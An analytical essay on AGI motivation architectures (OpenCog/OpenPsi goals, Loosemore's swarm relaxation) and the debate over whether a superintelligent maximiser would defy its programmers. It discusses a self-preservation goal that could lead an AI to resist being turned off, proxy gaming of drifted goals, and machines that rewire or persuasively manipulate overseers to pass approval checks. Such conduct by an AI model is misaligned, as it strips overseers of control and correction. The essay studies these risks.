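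### Eight goals as seeds

In 2015 IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published an essay in which Goertzel proposed a first set of top-level goals for an advanced OpenCog system:

- Joy: as much pleasure as possible for sentient beings across the universe.
- Growth: the creation of as much new pattern as possible throughout the universe.
- Choice: the greatest possible ability of sentient beings to make choices.
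- Continuity: the persistence of patterns over time.
- Novelty: new information in the system's own perceptions, actions and thoughts.
- Human pleasure and fulfilment: how pleased and fulfilled people as a whole appear to be.
- Human pleasure with the system: how pleased people appear to be with the AGI and their dealings with it.
- Self-preservation: the system keeps itself "alive".

Each system would have its own weighting of these goals. For example, Continuity counterbalances Growth, and their relative weights would make a system more or less conservative. Goertzel took the first four from his own ethical writings and added the others for practical reasons. He acknowledges that the list closely matches his personal values and expects experiments to change it.

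The goal of self-preservation is OpenCog's clearest departure from MicroPsi, which does not include survival among its needs. If an OpenCog agent reads a warning on a door about an odourless gas, it can infer that entering would end its existence and stay outside, even if it has no sensor for the gas. The same reasoning could lead it to resist being turned off. Goertzel suggests counting the goal as met if minds that developed from the present one continue to exist. Under that definition, a system with a reliable backup might have little reason to resist.

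Joy, Growth and Choice also differ from needs in having no target. A MicroPsi agent stops eating when it is full, but a goal of maximising pleasure in the universe can never be satisfied. Only the other goals and their weights limit how far the agent pursues it.

Goertzel meant such goals as "initial seeds" around which OpenCog forms its own goals, not as exact instructions like a thermostat's to keep the temperature within certain bounds. He would state most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He argues that human values are ambiguous too, and that the system would learn what the words mean by living and working with people.

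In Goertzel's own example of how this could go wrong, programmers define Novelty with a mathematical formula that takes too much computation to evaluate. The system would then develop approximations that are easier to compute in particular situations, and in practice it would pursue those. For instance, a robot that judged novelty by how much its camera image changed could satisfy that measure by watching television static. Goertzel recognizes that a bad approximation may also lead the system to conclude that it has nothing to gain from a better one. Reserving a fixed amount of effort for improving the approximations would not fully solve this, since the current subgoals would still influence how the system improved them. He says the same could happen with the goal of pleasing people.

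In *CogPrime*, Goertzel nevertheless claims that an AGI with explicit, commonsense ethical goals and rigorous reasoning under uncertainty should reliably behave more ethically than any human. Three years later he argued that OpenCog would absorb its teachers' values without most of their inconsistencies, partly because it would be less prone to wishful thinking. Good inference would help the system find out which actions serve its goals, but the system would not detect that its approximation of a goal had drifted from what the programmers meant unless it put effort into checking.

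By 2023 Goertzel had moved further from the idea of fixed goals. Influenced by the philosopher David Weinbaum, he described intelligence as a self-organising process in which goals emerge, guide behaviour for a time and then dissolve.

### What OpenPsi adds

If an agent's goals have fixed weights, it can't change its priorities as its needs change. Suppose a virtual dog gives food a weight of 1 and its owner's pleasure a weight of 2, and scores each action by multiplying probabilities by weights and adding the results. Fetching the ball has a 0.7 probability of pleasing the owner and brings no food, so it scores 1.4. Begging has a 0.8 probability of bringing food and a 0.2 probability of pleasing the owner, so it scores 1.2. The dog will keep fetching however hungry it gets. If hunger could raise the weight of food to 1.5, begging would score 1.6 and the dog would beg instead.

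OpenPsi gives OpenCog this kind of variable motivation. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues formalised part of Psi theory and borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi. They wanted to make the theory more useful to computer scientists, who had paid it little attention because Dörner had framed it as psychology. In a later paper, *OpenPsi*, they used the model to control a virtual robot in a game.

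The translation is fairly direct because a cognitive schematic resembles MicroPsi's triplets of situation, action and result. An OpenPsi rule specifies an action that will serve a given goal in a given context. The goal can be to satisfy a need (a "demand" in the code), and each such goal has its own urge.

In *Change OpenPsi rule definition*, the developer ferrouswheel (2019) proposed a new format for these rules, and a colleague explained in the discussion how the program chose among them. It checked whether each rule's context held, then calculated a weight from that result, the rule's truth value, its short-term importance, and the urges of the goals it could serve. It picked a rule partly at random, with heavier rules more likely to be chosen. Suppose, for example, that the weight is the product of these quantities and that two rules apply with equal importance, so importance can be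 left out. Greeting a visitor has a truth value of 0.7 and serves an urge of 0.5, which gives 0.35. Going to the charger has a truth value of 0.95 and serves an urge of 0.2, which gives 0.19. If chances are proportional to weights, the robot greets the visitor about 65% of the time. Random choice stops a slightly stronger motive from winning every time, but it can make a robot switch back and forth between two rules of similar weight unless something else commits it to one.

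OpenPsi also uses Psi theory's modulators. According to Mikeda and Goertzel, it adjusts them based on how novel, helpful, effortful or risky a situation is.

MicroPsi starts with needs, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) explains, while OpenCog starts with explicit goals. Starting with goals makes it easy to add an abstract one such as fairness, which nobody knows how to build a gauge for. But a need is harder to misread. A low battery reading has a fixed connection to the battery, whereas an OpenCog system must estimate for itself whether people are fulfilled, and may be wrong. OpenPsi combines the two approaches, so an agent can have needs with measured levels alongside goals whose fulfillment it can only estimate.

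### The state of the code

In *OpenPsi review*, Vepstas (2016), one of OpenPsi's developers, describes using it for a robot that could hold conversations. The robot's chat system contained almost 200,000 rules. Checking all of them took 15 minutes on his laptop, far too long for a single reply, so he was writing a faster way to find the relevant ones.

He also had trouble with actions made of several steps. If someone says something nice, the robot should raise its arm, wave and say "you're welcome". It can talk while it moves, but it must raise the arm before it waves, so the whole sequence has to go into one rule. Vepstas wondered how the program would handle a robot that waved hello while brandishing a knife. His colleague Nil Geisweiller replied that PLN could one day combine rules about waving and knives to estimate the danger. In 2016, OpenPsi still chose actions by a simpler method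 and did not yet use the probabilistic inference that was supposed to set OpenCog apart.

Two years later CICS-Oleg (2018), in *Can't find psi-run-per-demand and psi-step-per-demand*, reported that OpenPsi's example programs called functions that no longer existed. Linas Vepstas answered that the developers had recently changed the code and that deeper problems remained. He thought OpenPsi mixed a general system for planning and selecting rules, for questions such as "which steps will get this task done?", with a psychological model, for questions such as "if I feel happy, what goals should I have?". He and others had tried to separate the two but had not finished. He also considered the psychological part very naive.

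Multiple demands caused a further difficulty. A robot can stand on one leg and rub its belly, because the two tasks use different parts of the body. Vepstas contrasted this with raising a hand and scratching a knee, which the program could not treat as separate tasks. Weights alone do not solve such conflicts, because they represent how much each task matters but not whether the robot can do both at once. OpenPsi also could not pass details from one step of a plan to the next, such as which object the robot had picked up and should now hand to someone.

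Amen Belayneh, who maintained the code, disagreed that it was tangled, pointing out that the planning code and the psychological "dynamics" were already in separate modules. To prevent confusion, he suggested calling the planner Goal-Oriented Action Planning, a name from the games industry, and replacing the word "demand" in it with "goal". His proposal suggests that by then the planner handled a need like any other goal. Vepstas replied in November that if the planner still depended on the dynamics, the two were still tangled. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no adequate documentation explained what OpenPsi was, how it worked or how to use it.

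In June 2019 a developer noticed another weakness, described in *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect* (2019). If two rules linked the same action to different goals, OpenPsi assumed that the action would achieve both goals, whichever rule it had selected. Suppose a robot has one rule for telling jokes at parties to win affection and another for telling jokes in lessons to hold attention. OpenPsi would assume that a joke in a lesson would also win affection. This defeats part of the purpose of a cognitive schematic, since the same action can have very different effects in different contexts.

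The rule format also made the system harder to inspect. As ferrouswheel explained, each rule put its context and action into a single unordered link. OpenPsi kept a separate index of which was which, so anyone who looked only at the Atomspace would see the two mixed together. Geisweiller wanted the rules to mark actions explicitly so that PLN could reason about them. Explicit goals are easier to check than hidden ones only if the program also stores the connections between goals and actions in readable form.

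The developers never finished this work in the original repository. The OpenCog project has described that repository as obsolete since 2021, and its page still lists separating OpenPsi's "two unrelated ideas" as unfinished work. OpenCog still supported the Atomspace as of 2025. Because of these problems, OpenPsi provides little evidence about how a complete system of this kind would behave, but they are mostly ordinary software faults and do not refute the idea of multiple goals.

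### A version for conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel revised OpenPsi in 2026 for agents that mainly talk. Such an agent acts by answering, asking questions, using software tools or keeping quiet. Its needs are competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of the contact with the user), legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. It also keeps models of the world, itself and the user from one conversation to the next.

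The architecture is a synthesis that they have not fully implemented, so their examples describe what an agent should do. In one of them, a student comes to a meditation coach called CompanionAgent in distress. The agent goes through ten stages:

| Stage | What CompanionAgent does |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Notices signs of distress and recalls recent sessions |
| 2. Need estimation | Registers strong pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence |
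| 3. Cognitive modulation | Becomes more aroused, attends to detail and turns its attention outwards |
| 4. Feeling state | Labels this overall condition "concern" |
| 5. Appraisal | Interprets the situation as distress and a moment of openness |
| 6. Candidate generation | Lists possible acts, such as empathising, guiding the breath or staying silent |
| 7. Scoring and selection | Chooses to empathise and then guide the breath |
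| 8. Action execution | Carries out the chosen act |
| 9. Outcome evaluation and learning | Compares the effect on its needs with what it expected, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked |
| 10. Governor blending | Moves its motivational state gradually towards the new one |

Modulation comes before appraisal, so the agent's condition affects how it interprets what the user says. An agent with low affiliation might take a curt reply as a rejection, while a more settled agent might take it as a sign of tiredness. The last stage comes from MetaMo, a mathematical framework that limits how quickly an agent's motivation can change.

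The agent selects an abstract act before it produces any words, and it can choose silence. A second agent, ResearchAgent, uses the same mechanisms but gives more weight to competence, curiosity and uncertainty reduction. When a user asks for a summary of the literature on memory and sleep, ResearchAgent first asks the user to narrow the request, because a clearer request could prevent a long, misdirected search.

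The strength of each urge is

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the importance of need i, tᵢ its target and φᵢ a curve that can make large gaps disproportionately urgent. Mikeda and Goertzel define nᵢ as a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if nᵢ is the current level, since otherwise a growing deficit would shrink the gap.

The formula also uses a single target, while their text describes a band. Suppose the acceptable band for nurturing runs from 0.6 to 0.8. With a target of 0.6 and a rising curve, an agent at 0.3 feels a strong urge to care for the user. At 0.95 it feels little or no urge to add more care, but it has no urge to hold back either. To keep a need inside a band, designers would have to add an urge that grows when the level is too high.

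### Fast and slow choice

The agent makes its choice by two routes at once. The fast route responds to the most pressing need with little deliberation. The slow route compares the possible acts against all the goals. The agent then blends the two sets of preferences:

π(a) = λ · π_fast(a) + (1 − λ) · π_slow(a)

λ = σ(α · urgency + β · arousal − γ · need for resolution)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The need for resolution rises when a situation is ambiguous, uncertain or ethically risky. Designers set the constants α, β and γ.

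In the case of the distressed student, suppose the fast route gives empathy alone a preference of 0.7 and empathy followed by a breathing exercise 0.3, while the slow route gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that the three constants are all 1. With an urgency of 0.4, an arousal of 0.7 and a need for resolution of 0.9, λ is 0.55, and the combination scores higher, at 0.525 to 0.475. If urgency and arousal both rise to 0.9, λ becomes 0.71, and empathy alone scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.44. The agent thus shifts gradually from deliberation to reaction.

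### When an objection becomes a veto

For the slow route, Mikeda and Goertzel give a scoring formula:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ(a))^(1/pᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ(a))

For each goal i, the agent rates the act on pᵢ considerations in its favour, C, and takes the geometric mean of the ratings. It multiplies this mean by 1 − D for each objection, D, and by the goal's weight, w, then adds up the results for all the goals.

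The geometric mean makes it hard for one good rating to offset a bad one. Ratings of 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.5 but a geometric mean of only 0.1. Mikeda and Goertzel also write that the objections give "veto-like force" to strong concerns, especially about legitimacy or safety, but whether this happens depends on which goals the designers attach the objections to.

Suppose CompanionAgent has two goals, legitimacy and competence, each with a weight of 0.5. It considers recommending a strenuous breathing exercise to a student with a heart condition. Under legitimacy, the exercise is rated 0.9 because the student asked for it and 0.4 because it is only loosely within the agent's role, which gives a geometric mean of 0.6. An objection of 0.9, for the danger to the student's heart, reduces this to 0.06. Under competence, the exercise scores 0.9 because it is an effective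 technique, and there is no objection. Its total is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.48. A gentle alternative that scores 0.45 on both goals, with no objections, totals only 0.45, so the agent recommends the dangerous exercise.

Even an absolute objection of 1 would reduce the exercise's score only to 0.45, equal to that of the safe alternative. If the designers attach the 0.9 objection to both goals, the exercise's score drops to 0.075, well below the alternative. The formula multiplies within a goal but adds across goals, so an objection works as a veto only if it applies to every goal. An objection to a single goal has less effect when there are more goals. CompanionAgent's full list has eight, and if they have equal weights, an objection attached only to legitimacy can remove at most an eighth of the maximum possible score.

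Designers could instead raise the weight of legitimacy. With weights of 0.8 for legitimacy and 0.2 for competence, the exercise would score 0.23 and the alternative would still score 0.45. But legitimacy would then also dominate choices that involved no danger. A simpler solution is to discard any act with a serious objection before scoring begins.

The discarded act must also be unavailable to the fast route. Mikeda and Goertzel place the weighing of objections in the slow route, so urgency can weaken even an objection that applies to every goal. Suppose the slow route gives the breathing exercise a preference of 0 and the alternative 1, while the fast route gives them 0.8 and 0.2. In the urgent case above, with λ at 0.71, the agent chooses the exercise by 0.57 to 0.43. Ethical risk raises the need for resolution and so shifts weight to the slow route, but not enough here to change the choice.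 With γ set to 3 instead of 1, λ would fall to 0.29 and the agent would choose the safe alternative. The size of any such objection would depend on legitimacy, and Mikeda and Goertzel have yet to settle how the agent should represent it.

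## Motivation as the satisfaction of many weak constraints

MicroPsi and OpenCog each give an agent a short list of needs or goals that a programmer can read and edit. Loosemore wanted to replace such lists with weak constraints and relaxation, two ideas from connectionism, an approach in cognitive science that models the mind as a network of simple interacting units.

### How a network settles

In a 1986 chapter that Loosemore draws on, James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton argued that people perceive and remember by satisfying many weak constraints at once. McClelland and Rumelhart had already built a model that read damaged words this way, without a specific rule for damaged letters. Suppose a word begins with W, O and R, and its last letter is blotted and could be a K or another R. The visible marks support both equally, but W, O, R and K all support the word WORK, which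 in turn supports K, and no word supports a second R. After a few rounds of mutual adjustment, the model settles on K.

The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 why a network of this general kind can come to rest. Let each unit i have a state sᵢ of +1 (on) or −1 (off), and let each link have a weight wᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two units should match and negative if they should differ. The energy of the network is

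E = −Σ wᵢⱼ · sᵢ · sⱼ

with the sum taken over all linked pairs. Every satisfied link lowers the energy and every violated link raises it. The units take turns. Each adds up the signals from its neighbours, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ, and flips only if this total has the opposite sign to its own state. A flip changes the energy by 2 · sᵢ · hᵢ, which is negative in exactly those cases. The energy therefore falls with every flip, and since the network has a finite number of states, the flipping must stop. It may stop at a poor compromise, if every single flip from there would make matters worse.

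Hopfield's proof assumes that links work equally in both directions and that units change one at a time. If unit A is driven to match B while B is driven to differ from A, the two never settle. Loosemore's units would contain their own internal mechanisms, so they might not meet these assumptions. In online discussions, he accepted that designs like his have no mathematical guarantees, but he thought they could still be far more reliable than designs with such guarantees.

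Even a network that does meet the assumptions may be unable to satisfy all its constraints. Suppose the household robot has a unit A for pleasing its owner, B for clearing the table and C for making a noise. Clearing the table pleases the owner, so the link A–B is +1. Crockery clatters, so B–C is +1. The owner has a headache, so A–C is −1. If A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C, which the link A–C forbids. No state satisfies all three links:

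| What the robot settles on | A | B | C | Violated links | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please the owner by clearing the table noisily | +1 | +1 | +1 | A–C | −1 |
| Please the owner by clearing the table silently | +1 | +1 | −1 | B–C | −1 |
| Please the owner by leaving the table and keeping quiet | +1 | −1 | −1 | A–B | −1 |
| Please the owner by leaving the table and making a noise | +1 | −1 | +1 | All three | +3 |

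Reversing every sign gives the other four states, which have the same energies. If the network starts in one of the six states with energy −1, it stays there, because the neighbours of each unit either support its state or cancel out. The starting state therefore determines which link the network violates. From the two states with energy +3, the outcome depends on which unit flips first. If units flipped at random when their signals cancelled, the robot would wander among the six compromises indefinitely.

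The compromise in the second row is a kind of wishful thinking, because the network resolves its conflict by settling into a state in which the table is cleared without noise. The link between clearing and noise encodes a fact about crockery, while the link between noise and pleasing the owner encodes a wish, but relaxation can violate either one just as easily. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the factual links stronger or hold some units fixed.

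Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, describes fixed units of this sort. Signals from the retina, for example, set the states of some units regardless of what their neighbours favour, and larger structures form around them, much as molecules form in a soup of atoms. He treats motivation as another source of fixed units, many of them and scattered, which bias both the choice of aims and the means of reaching them. Sensor readings can correct the robot's expectation of clearing the plates silently once they start to clatter, but no reading contradicts that expectation while the robot is still planning.

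### Two classes of machine

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore uses relaxation to define one of two broad classes of AI. He says he is describing "Canonical Logical AI" as other writers imagine it, and he offers Swarm Relaxation Intelligence as the alternative:

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols that each stand for something in the world | Units that may have no readable meaning |
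| Inside each element | Nothing that would make combinations behave unpredictably | Active machinery, so that combinations behave like a swarm |
| Thinking | Rules join symbols into statements, each with a degree of truth | Units change state to satisfy weak constraints between them |
| Motivation | Written goals, a way of deriving subgoals, and an expected utility function to maximise | Relaxation, as in thinking |

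The conditions on the logical class apply only to the core of the system, so a logical AI could still use a neural network to process images. Loosemore traces the way logical AIs handle goals back to means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early programs used to break a problem into smaller ones.

Neither MicroPsi nor OpenCog fits this division well. OpenCog has readable symbols and degrees of truth, but it pursues several goals and picks some of its actions partly at random. MicroPsi spreads activation through a network, yet a programmer can read the level of every need. Loosemore allows for such cases by placing the two classes at the ends of a continuum in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper that he posted on the forum LessWrong. Engineers who build logical systems add "sanity checks" to catch absurd conclusions. As they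 add more, the checks make up more of the design, until at the far end of the continuum checking is all the system does.

The same version states that nobody has yet built a swarm relaxation AGI. Researchers had built neural networks that could serve as parts of one, but Loosemore knew of little or no work on using relaxation for a whole architecture. He told the forum's readers that he was keeping much of his design private because the mechanisms that would make its motivation safe would also make it very powerful.

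Loosemore had once suggested a way to test the idea. An October 2005 message on the SL4 mailing list, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, quotes his plan to build small cognitive systems with different motivational systems and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. Researchers would watch how the systems cooperated and responded to threats, and look for "telltale signs of breakdown". Neither version of his paper reports such a test.

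### Why no single error should be fatal

Loosemore argues that a swarm system's motives are robust because they rest on a great many weak constraints. No single constraint can determine what the system does, and the constraints support one another, so if one goes wrong, the rest correct the system. A dangerous motive could therefore take hold only if a large share of the constraints failed together, which Loosemore considers extremely unlikely.

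Loosemore illustrates this with a cosmic ray that strikes the hardware of the motivation module. The damage might disturb a few constraints, but creating a new, violent motive this way would be like a cosmic ray hitting a person and giving them a working third arm a second later. Both a working motive and a working arm need many parts that fit together, and random damage almost never produces them.

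In the discussion of his LessWrong essay, he extended the argument to situations designers never thought of. A programmer who forbids a machine to force people into anything might forget to mention psychological manipulation, which needs no force. In a constraint system, he argued, the concept of manipulation would already be linked to deception, deception to harm, and harm to unfriendliness. A plan to manipulate people would conflict with all of these, even if nobody had explicitly forbidden it. He concluded that such a system would have no hidden cases in which a concept suddenly gave a disastrous result.

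This is an attractive feature, and the blotted-letter model does handle blots that its programmers never described. But it depends on the system having the relevant links. If the system has learned about manipulation mainly from advertising textbooks, its strongest links may connect manipulation with skill and success.

The claim that no constraint dominates also needs qualifying, because a weak constraint decides the outcome whenever the others are evenly balanced, as they often are in conflicts of motive. Suppose the robot from the table above is clearing the dishes noisily, and its designers add a push against noise that is half as strong as any of the links. Unit C receives +1 from the clearing unit and −1 from the pleasing unit, which cancel, so the extra −0.5 flips it. A mistake in the weak constraint would decide the outcome in the same way.

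### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging many constraints can greatly reduce the effect of errors in individual ones. Suppose that each of n constraints gives an action a score containing a random error with standard deviation σ, and that the system acts on the mean score. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean has standard deviation σ/√n. With 10,000 constraints, this is 0.01σ.

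If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread becomes

σ · √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 constraints, this is σ · √(0.00009 + 0.1), or about 0.32σ. Adding constraints shrinks the first term under the root but never touches the second:

| Number of constraints | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100σ | 0.141σ | 0.330σ |
| 10,000 | 0.010σ | 0.100σ | 0.316σ |
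| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.100σ | 0.316σ |

At a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand or even a million constraints give no more protection than ten independent ones. Someone comparing constraints in pairs could easily overlook a correlation that small.

A reader on LessWrong made this objection, doubting that the errors in different constraints are really uncorrelated. Loosemore agreed that this was the heart of the disagreement. He answered that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent, and compared them to the molecules of a gas, where any small group has a negligible effect on the whole.

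The comparison works for random damage such as the cosmic ray, but not for flaws that constraints pick up from shared training. Suppose people train an assistant by rating its answers, and they tend to mistake confident answers for correct ones. Every constraint that learns from these ratings will slightly favour confident answers. Each constraint's error is small, but the errors all push in the same direction, so the system as a whole will give confident answers even when it has little basis for them.

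Yudkowsky had already described an extreme case of such a shared flaw. In passages that Loosemore quotes, he imagines programmers who train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and then build a superintelligent machine that seeks whatever the network classifies as happiness. The machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky points out that even a million training examples might not rule this out if none of them was a microscopic smiley. Loosemore uses the story to illustrate what is wrong with logical AI, but the part that fails is a connectionist network with its knowledge spread over many links. The links fail together because they were all trained on the same photographs. Loosemore could reply that in a true swarm system the classifier would be only one influence among many, and that everything else the machine knew about happiness would count against the smileys.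 That would help to the extent that this other knowledge came from different sources and influenced the machine's choices.

The argument about mutual support has a similar problem. Loosemore expects a system with enough mutually reinforcing constraints to keep returning to "a large global attractor", a region of states towards which all nearby states lead. Hopfield's networks do this, and their behaviour is easy to calculate. Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern, with a link between every pair of units that favours the states the two have in that pattern. If 20 units are wrong, about 80 links push each unit towards its stored state and about 20 push it away, so the network corrects all 20. But if 60 are wrong, about 60 links push each unit away from its stored state and only about 40 push it towards that state, so the network flips the 40 correct units. It then settles in the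 exact opposite of the stored pattern, which has the same energy and is just as stable.

Mutual support therefore protects whatever most of the constraints already favour. Loosemore's claim includes the assumption that the system starts out broadly empathic towards people. To achieve this, he proposes copying the human motivational system without the modules for selfishness and aggression, which would leave "an altruistic saint". But if whole modules can produce selfishness or aggression, then constraints do come in groups that act together. A designer who kept the wrong module, or misjudged what a module did, would then make the kind of error that averaging does not remove.

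In the same forum discussion, another critic questioned whether relaxation has an answer to converge on when the subject is values. Loosemore had compared a swarm system's judgments to seeing, in which a thousand clues in a scene settle into an interpretation that fits nearly all of them. The critic replied that a scene has a correct interpretation, whereas people disagree about what they would want a powerful machine to do. The clues fit together largely because one arrangement of objects caused them all. Constraints drawn from many people's values have no such common cause, so the network might have many resting places of similar energy, as the robot with the noisy crockery does. Loosemore thought the critic had misunderstood weak constraints, since a harmful plan would require thousands of them to fail independently at the same moment. But the critic's point was that other constraints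 might outweigh those thousands without any of them failing.

### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore also argued that the danger people see in utility maximisers is imaginary. The dopamine drip in his title comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, had published a variant in which a superintelligence told to maximise happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are.

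Loosemore sees a conflict in the story between the machine being too intelligent for anyone to stop and its belief that benevolence might mean doing something to people violently against their will. If a person proposed to rewire everyone's brain, listeners would doubt that person's sanity. He asks why the same proposal from a machine should count as superintelligent.

He traces the conflict to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine under this doctrine never considers, whatever the evidence, that faulty reasoning may have led it to a wrong conclusion. It can attach probabilities to its beliefs, but once it has concluded that the drip is the best plan, it will not reconsider.

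A superintelligent machine, however, would know that it makes mistakes. According to Loosemore, it would understand that many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that new information may overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain unavoidable errors. It would also know that its reasoning engine may change, with unexpected effects on long chains of inference, and that it has to cut searches short for lack of time or memory, so its conclusions may depend on where it stopped. When the programmers tell it that the drip is the result of a design error, it already knows that such errors can happen. To go ahead anyway, it would have to act as if it were infallible despite knowing that it isn't.

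The longer version adds that a machine that can ignore a glaring inconsistency over the dopamine drip has probably ignored others throughout its development. A machine with that habit would never have learned enough to become superintelligent, so it could not threaten anyone.

### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

The most common reply to Loosemore is that he has mistaken a fixed goal for a fixed belief. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion among readers of his essay, a critic explains that Yudkowsky does not expect the nanny to be certain of anything. It would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs, including by learning that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It would still carry on, because it aims to make people happy in the sense its code defines, and that aim doesn't include doing what the programmers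 wanted.

Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, summarized this reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care," and the phrase became its usual name. Greater intelligence gives a machine a better picture of the world, including human wishes, but does not by itself make the machine try to fulfil them. Bensinger also points out that programmers have to write the machine's first goals before it is intelligent enough to explain what they should have written. They could tell it to adopt better goals once it understands what people value, but they would have to code that instruction too, using their own imperfect idea of what to look for.

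An example shows how the two sides differ. Suppose the nanny's utility function counts only pleasure. The drip has a 0.9 chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces none, so its expected utility is 90, while leaving people alone yields 60. The programmers object, and the nanny becomes 99% sure that they never wanted the drip. The expected utilities are still 90 and 60, because the utility function has no term for what the programmers wanted.

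Suppose that a second machine's utility function is to achieve whatever its programmers meant, and that it is unsure what that was. The drip is again worth 90 if they meant pleasure alone, but −100 if they meant a good life. Leaving people alone is worth 60 either way. At first the machine assigns a 95% probability to their having meant pleasure alone, so the drip scores 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 100 = 80.5 and beats leaving people alone. The programmers' objection reduces this probability to 1%. The drip now scores 0.01 × 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −98.1, so the machine drops the plan.

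Both machines know that they are fallible, and both maximise expected utility, but only the second responds to the objection. A utility maximiser can therefore respond to its programmers' objections without being a constraint system. Bensinger's difficulty remains, since somebody has to write "whatever the programmers meant" as a function that a computer can evaluate. A constraint system has a similar problem, because a unit for "the programmers object" may be fully active and still have no effect on the units for action if neither design nor learning has linked them.

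Loosemore answered in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that his doctrine was only a label for behaviour his opponents themselves predicted. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, a researcher whose warnings about AI he had criticised, readily agreed at the 2014 workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the systems they were discussing. Loosemore gave the example of a superintelligent gardener that sets out to pick strawberries. Its planning engine concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The gardener knows that only charcoal will reach the kitchen, and it hears the people there protesting. If its design forces it to go ahead, it acts as though its planning engine were always right, which Loosemore calls an implicit belief in its own infallibility.

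People who send a machine for strawberries want something to eat, and a flamethrower would burn the fruit. If the gardener's goal includes edible fruit, an intelligent machine would notice that the flamethrower plan defeats that goal. The nanny's plan, however, achieves the nanny's own goal and fails only by everyone else's standard. Loosemore's argument is convincing against a machine that misjudges how to reach its goal, but he needs it to work against a machine that correctly judges how to reach a goal its designers regret.

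During the exchange, another reader pointed out that the label's meaning had changed. In the essay, the machine regards its conclusions as "sacrosanct", but in the strawberry example it sees that the plan is foolish and cannot help carrying it out. Loosemore saw no substantial difference and said he had meant something close to the second. He then conceded that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the scenarios. This did not worry him, because he expected machines built on those mechanisms to behave incoherently from the start and never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

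His case therefore rests on the argument from the machine's history, which assumes that a bad goal would spoil the machine's thinking in general. But people who know that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children still use contraception, and this doesn't make them worse at engineering or chess. A machine with a fixed, bad goal could likewise make accurate predictions about everything, including how dismayed its programmers would be. Its development might not reveal the bad goal either. In the smiley-face case that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine works well as long as it is weak, because making real people smile is then the best way for it to get smiles.

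Another participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* thought the two sides were reasoning correctly from different assumptions about architecture. Yudkowsky's side pictures a machine that stores its goals separately, where new knowledge does not affect them. Loosemore pictures a machine without that separation, in which any piece of knowledge can influence any plan, and he wonders what could keep a contradiction isolated. Both designs are possible. Loosemore is right that intelligence alone does not lead to the nanny's behaviour, but it does not prevent that behaviour either, as his critics point out.

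### Checks that a maximiser can get round

Loosemore also relies on code that checks the machine's plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky warns that a machine might rewire the programmers to pass this check. Loosemore replies that this would happen only because Yudkowsky has tacitly assumed that efficiency ranks above every other directive. He argues that designers could just as easily place efficiency far down the list, and then the machine would have no reason to prefer rewiring people to asking them.

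A scene in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows why reordering priorities may not be enough. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that steers events towards futures that score highly on a function its user defines. It has a Regret Button, and every function automatically gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. The user makes a wish, sees it going wrong and reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills the user first. The button remains unpressed, so the future scores very well.

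The Outcome Pump gives avoiding regret an extremely high priority, which makes matters worse because its function measures regret by whether a button is pressed. Loosemore's check would avoid this particular failure if no plan could begin until people had approved it, since the machine could not drop a beam on the people before asking them. But it could still choose which facts to mention and how to phrase the question, and it would have an incentive to ask persuasively if it gained from approval. Loosemore would reply that in a swarm system a thousand constraints against deception would also affect the wording, but this again relies on those constraints being sound.

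### Whether a maximiser would rebuild itself

Loosemore ends his paper by predicting that a logical AI that knew about the contradiction in its design would want to remove it. The best way to do so would be to take as much context into account as possible, so the AI would turn itself into a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence and put the checking code in the most secure place it could find. Even the worst-designed maximiser would end up safe in this way.

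The forum version supplies the intermediate steps. According to Loosemore, developers who came close to a human-level logical AI would first have it help redesign itself, long before they gave it access to any dopamine. It would report that its reasoning engine contained a contradiction and recommend relaxation instead. It would base this recommendation on its own predicted growing instability and not on human values, so the safety of the new design would be a side effect.

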